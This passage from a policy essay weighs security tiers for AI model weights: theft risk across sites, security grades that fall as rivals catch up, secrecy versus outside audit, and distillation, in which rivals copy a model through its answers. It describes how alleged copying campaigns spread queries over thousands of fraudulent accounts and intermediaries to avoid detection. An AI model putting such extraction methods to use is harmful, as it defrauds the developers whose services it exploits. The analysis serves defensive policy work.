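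A spy can steal a model from whichever site guards it worst. Suppose that a developer keeps the same weights at five sites. One is a government site with a 1% yearly chance of theft, and the other four are commercial data centres with a 10% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights somewhere is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 35%.

Making the government site ten times safer lowers this only to about 34%. Halving the risk at the four commercial sites lowers it to about 19%.

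The objection is correct about tiers that apply to buildings, but it is much weaker if the tier applies to the file, so that every copy needs the same protection wherever it is. That rule would cover an awkward case among the four workloads, which arises when a company starts selling its newest model and the serving hall holds the same weights as the training hall. The company would have to protect the serving hall just as well, delay the release, or accept a greater risk for the sake of sales.

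DOE can use only its contracts to require equal security for every copy of a model. It could refuse to let a tenant hold a frontier model at Savannah River unless the owner showed that its other copies were equally secure, but the owner might prefer to use another site. Security tiers work best for a model trained on weapons data, since the government controls every copy.

### Grades that change

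The operator should protect a training run from the start at the grade it expects the finished model to need. The weights start as worthless random numbers but may end as the most valuable file on the site. If protection rose only as the weights gained value, an intruder who got in during the first week could wait until they were worth stealing, and the operator could not vet 200 technicians halfway through the run. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2023 order required records good enough to confirm, before anyone moved nuclear material, that the move would not take a location above its approved category. The equivalent here is to check, before training begins, that the hall is secure enough for the model the run should produce. If tests on a checkpoint show more ability than expected, the operator can stop copying weights to other sites until it has reviewed the grade.

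Buildings are harder to change than rules. DOE has met this problem too. Its 2021 order required underground storage for the most sensitive nuclear assets, but only in facilities built after 15 July 1994, presumably because nobody could bury the older ones. An AI site can avoid some of this by preparing early. Suppose that shielding costs $100 million during construction and $500 million in a finished hall. Leaving aside interest, it pays to include the shielding at the start if the chance of needing it later is more than:

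$100 million ÷ $500 million = 20%.

Computing work is also easier to move than plutonium. If a hall can't meet the security grade that a new model needs, the company can train that model in another hall and use the first for less sensitive work. This works only if a hall that meets the grade already exists, so someone has to build it before the need is certain.

A finished model usually becomes less sensitive as others catch up. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The leading American model scored about 142 in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 163, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 158. The top American score rose 21 points in at most 21 months, or at least one point a month on average. At that rate,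 the 5-point gap between the two newer models equals about five months of progress or less.

Other estimates for open-weight models are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds a longer lag in cyber skills, which worry security agencies most.

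With gaps this short, a thief could wait half a year and download something as good. This weakens the case for expensive protection of older models, so a model's grade should fall on a schedule. If the loss from a theft starts at $20 billion and halves every five months, it reaches the $5 billion break-even point after ten months, and the company could then move the model to a cheaper tier.

The lag between models is a poor argument for relaxing protection at a training site. Estimates of the lag compare models that the public can already use, while a spy in a training hall could take one that is still months from release. A lead of a few months in finding software flaws could also matter a great deal to an intelligence service. The hall has to stay in the top tier even after a model's file leaves that tier, because the site will be training another model by then. Weapons data does not become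 any less sensitive with age.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Strict tiers hinder outside critics as well as spies. Independent researchers find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss, and many of them could not get into an SL5 site. A company could also label a document sensitive because it is embarrassing. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether secrecy is justified, as with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which redacts caveats on six of ten security controls.

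A tier can require more scrutiny as well as more secrecy, as the U.S. Department of Energy's nuclear rules did. Its 2023 order required Category I and II sites to keep the staff who account for nuclear material independent of those who run the plant, and to test their guards, alarms and accounting together at least once a year. At every site, nobody could be the sole auditor of records they were responsible for. An AI site in the top tier could have similar duties, with cleared inspectors from outside the company. It could also publish its grade and whether it had passed its tests without revealing how its defences work.

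Outsiders could also test a model without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart describe using confidential computing to run only code that both sides have approved, while keeping each side's secrets from the other. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the best-resourced states, and the attacks on server memory have since given more reason for doubt. The method is more promising inside a guarded building. But it suits planned tests better than open-ended research, so models in the top tier would still miss some useful criticism. This is another reason not to put ordinary workloads there.

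### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also train its own model on the answers from a competitor's model, without needing the weights. Engineers call this distillation, and companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Most terms of service forbid customers from building competing models this way.

The American government has accused Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models on a huge scale. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told federal agencies that mostly Chinese groups were doing this through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

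In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that scored only five points lower. The companies allegedly used "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass questions to American services and conceal who is asking.

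Some of the advisory's details are wrong. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1. The agencies also published little of their evidence. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. SCSP stresses that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and that China's progress may also reflect good engineering.

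If Anthropic's figures are right, they show why such copying is hard to stop. It attributes 28.8 million of the exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 45 days:

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 45 days ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day.

A busy office worker might ask as many questions. No fence, vetting scheme or limit on outgoing data would catch this.

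Distillation weakens the case for guarding a model that is already on sale. The loss in the break-even rule should count only what a thief would gain beyond what he could learn by querying the model. If querying yields half the value, the loss from stealing the older closed model falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. But the case for guarding frontier training is almost unaffected, since outsiders can't query a model that nobody has released. The same is true of o3 as Los Alamos runs it, although anyone could query the commercial version. Distillation therefore widens the gap between the tiers in how much protection is justified.

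Even when a model is on sale, a rival gains more by stealing its weights than by imitating it through distillation. Distillation requires chips, engineers and a capable model to train, and it may copy some skills much better than others. A thief with the weights gets all the model's skills at once and can study how it works. But distillation is far less risky than theft. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, describes it as a cheap way to improve weaker models, and doubts that the administration's plan to counter it will worry Chinese laboratories.

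Defences against copying belong in the tier for serving closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for accounts that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open, and to share their findings with cloud providers and competitors, since each may see only part of a campaign. They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the stolen data less useful. This could work against a rival, but a company will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A laboratory that buys access to a commercial model should insist on an exemption, because its scientists could otherwise receive worse answers without knowing it.
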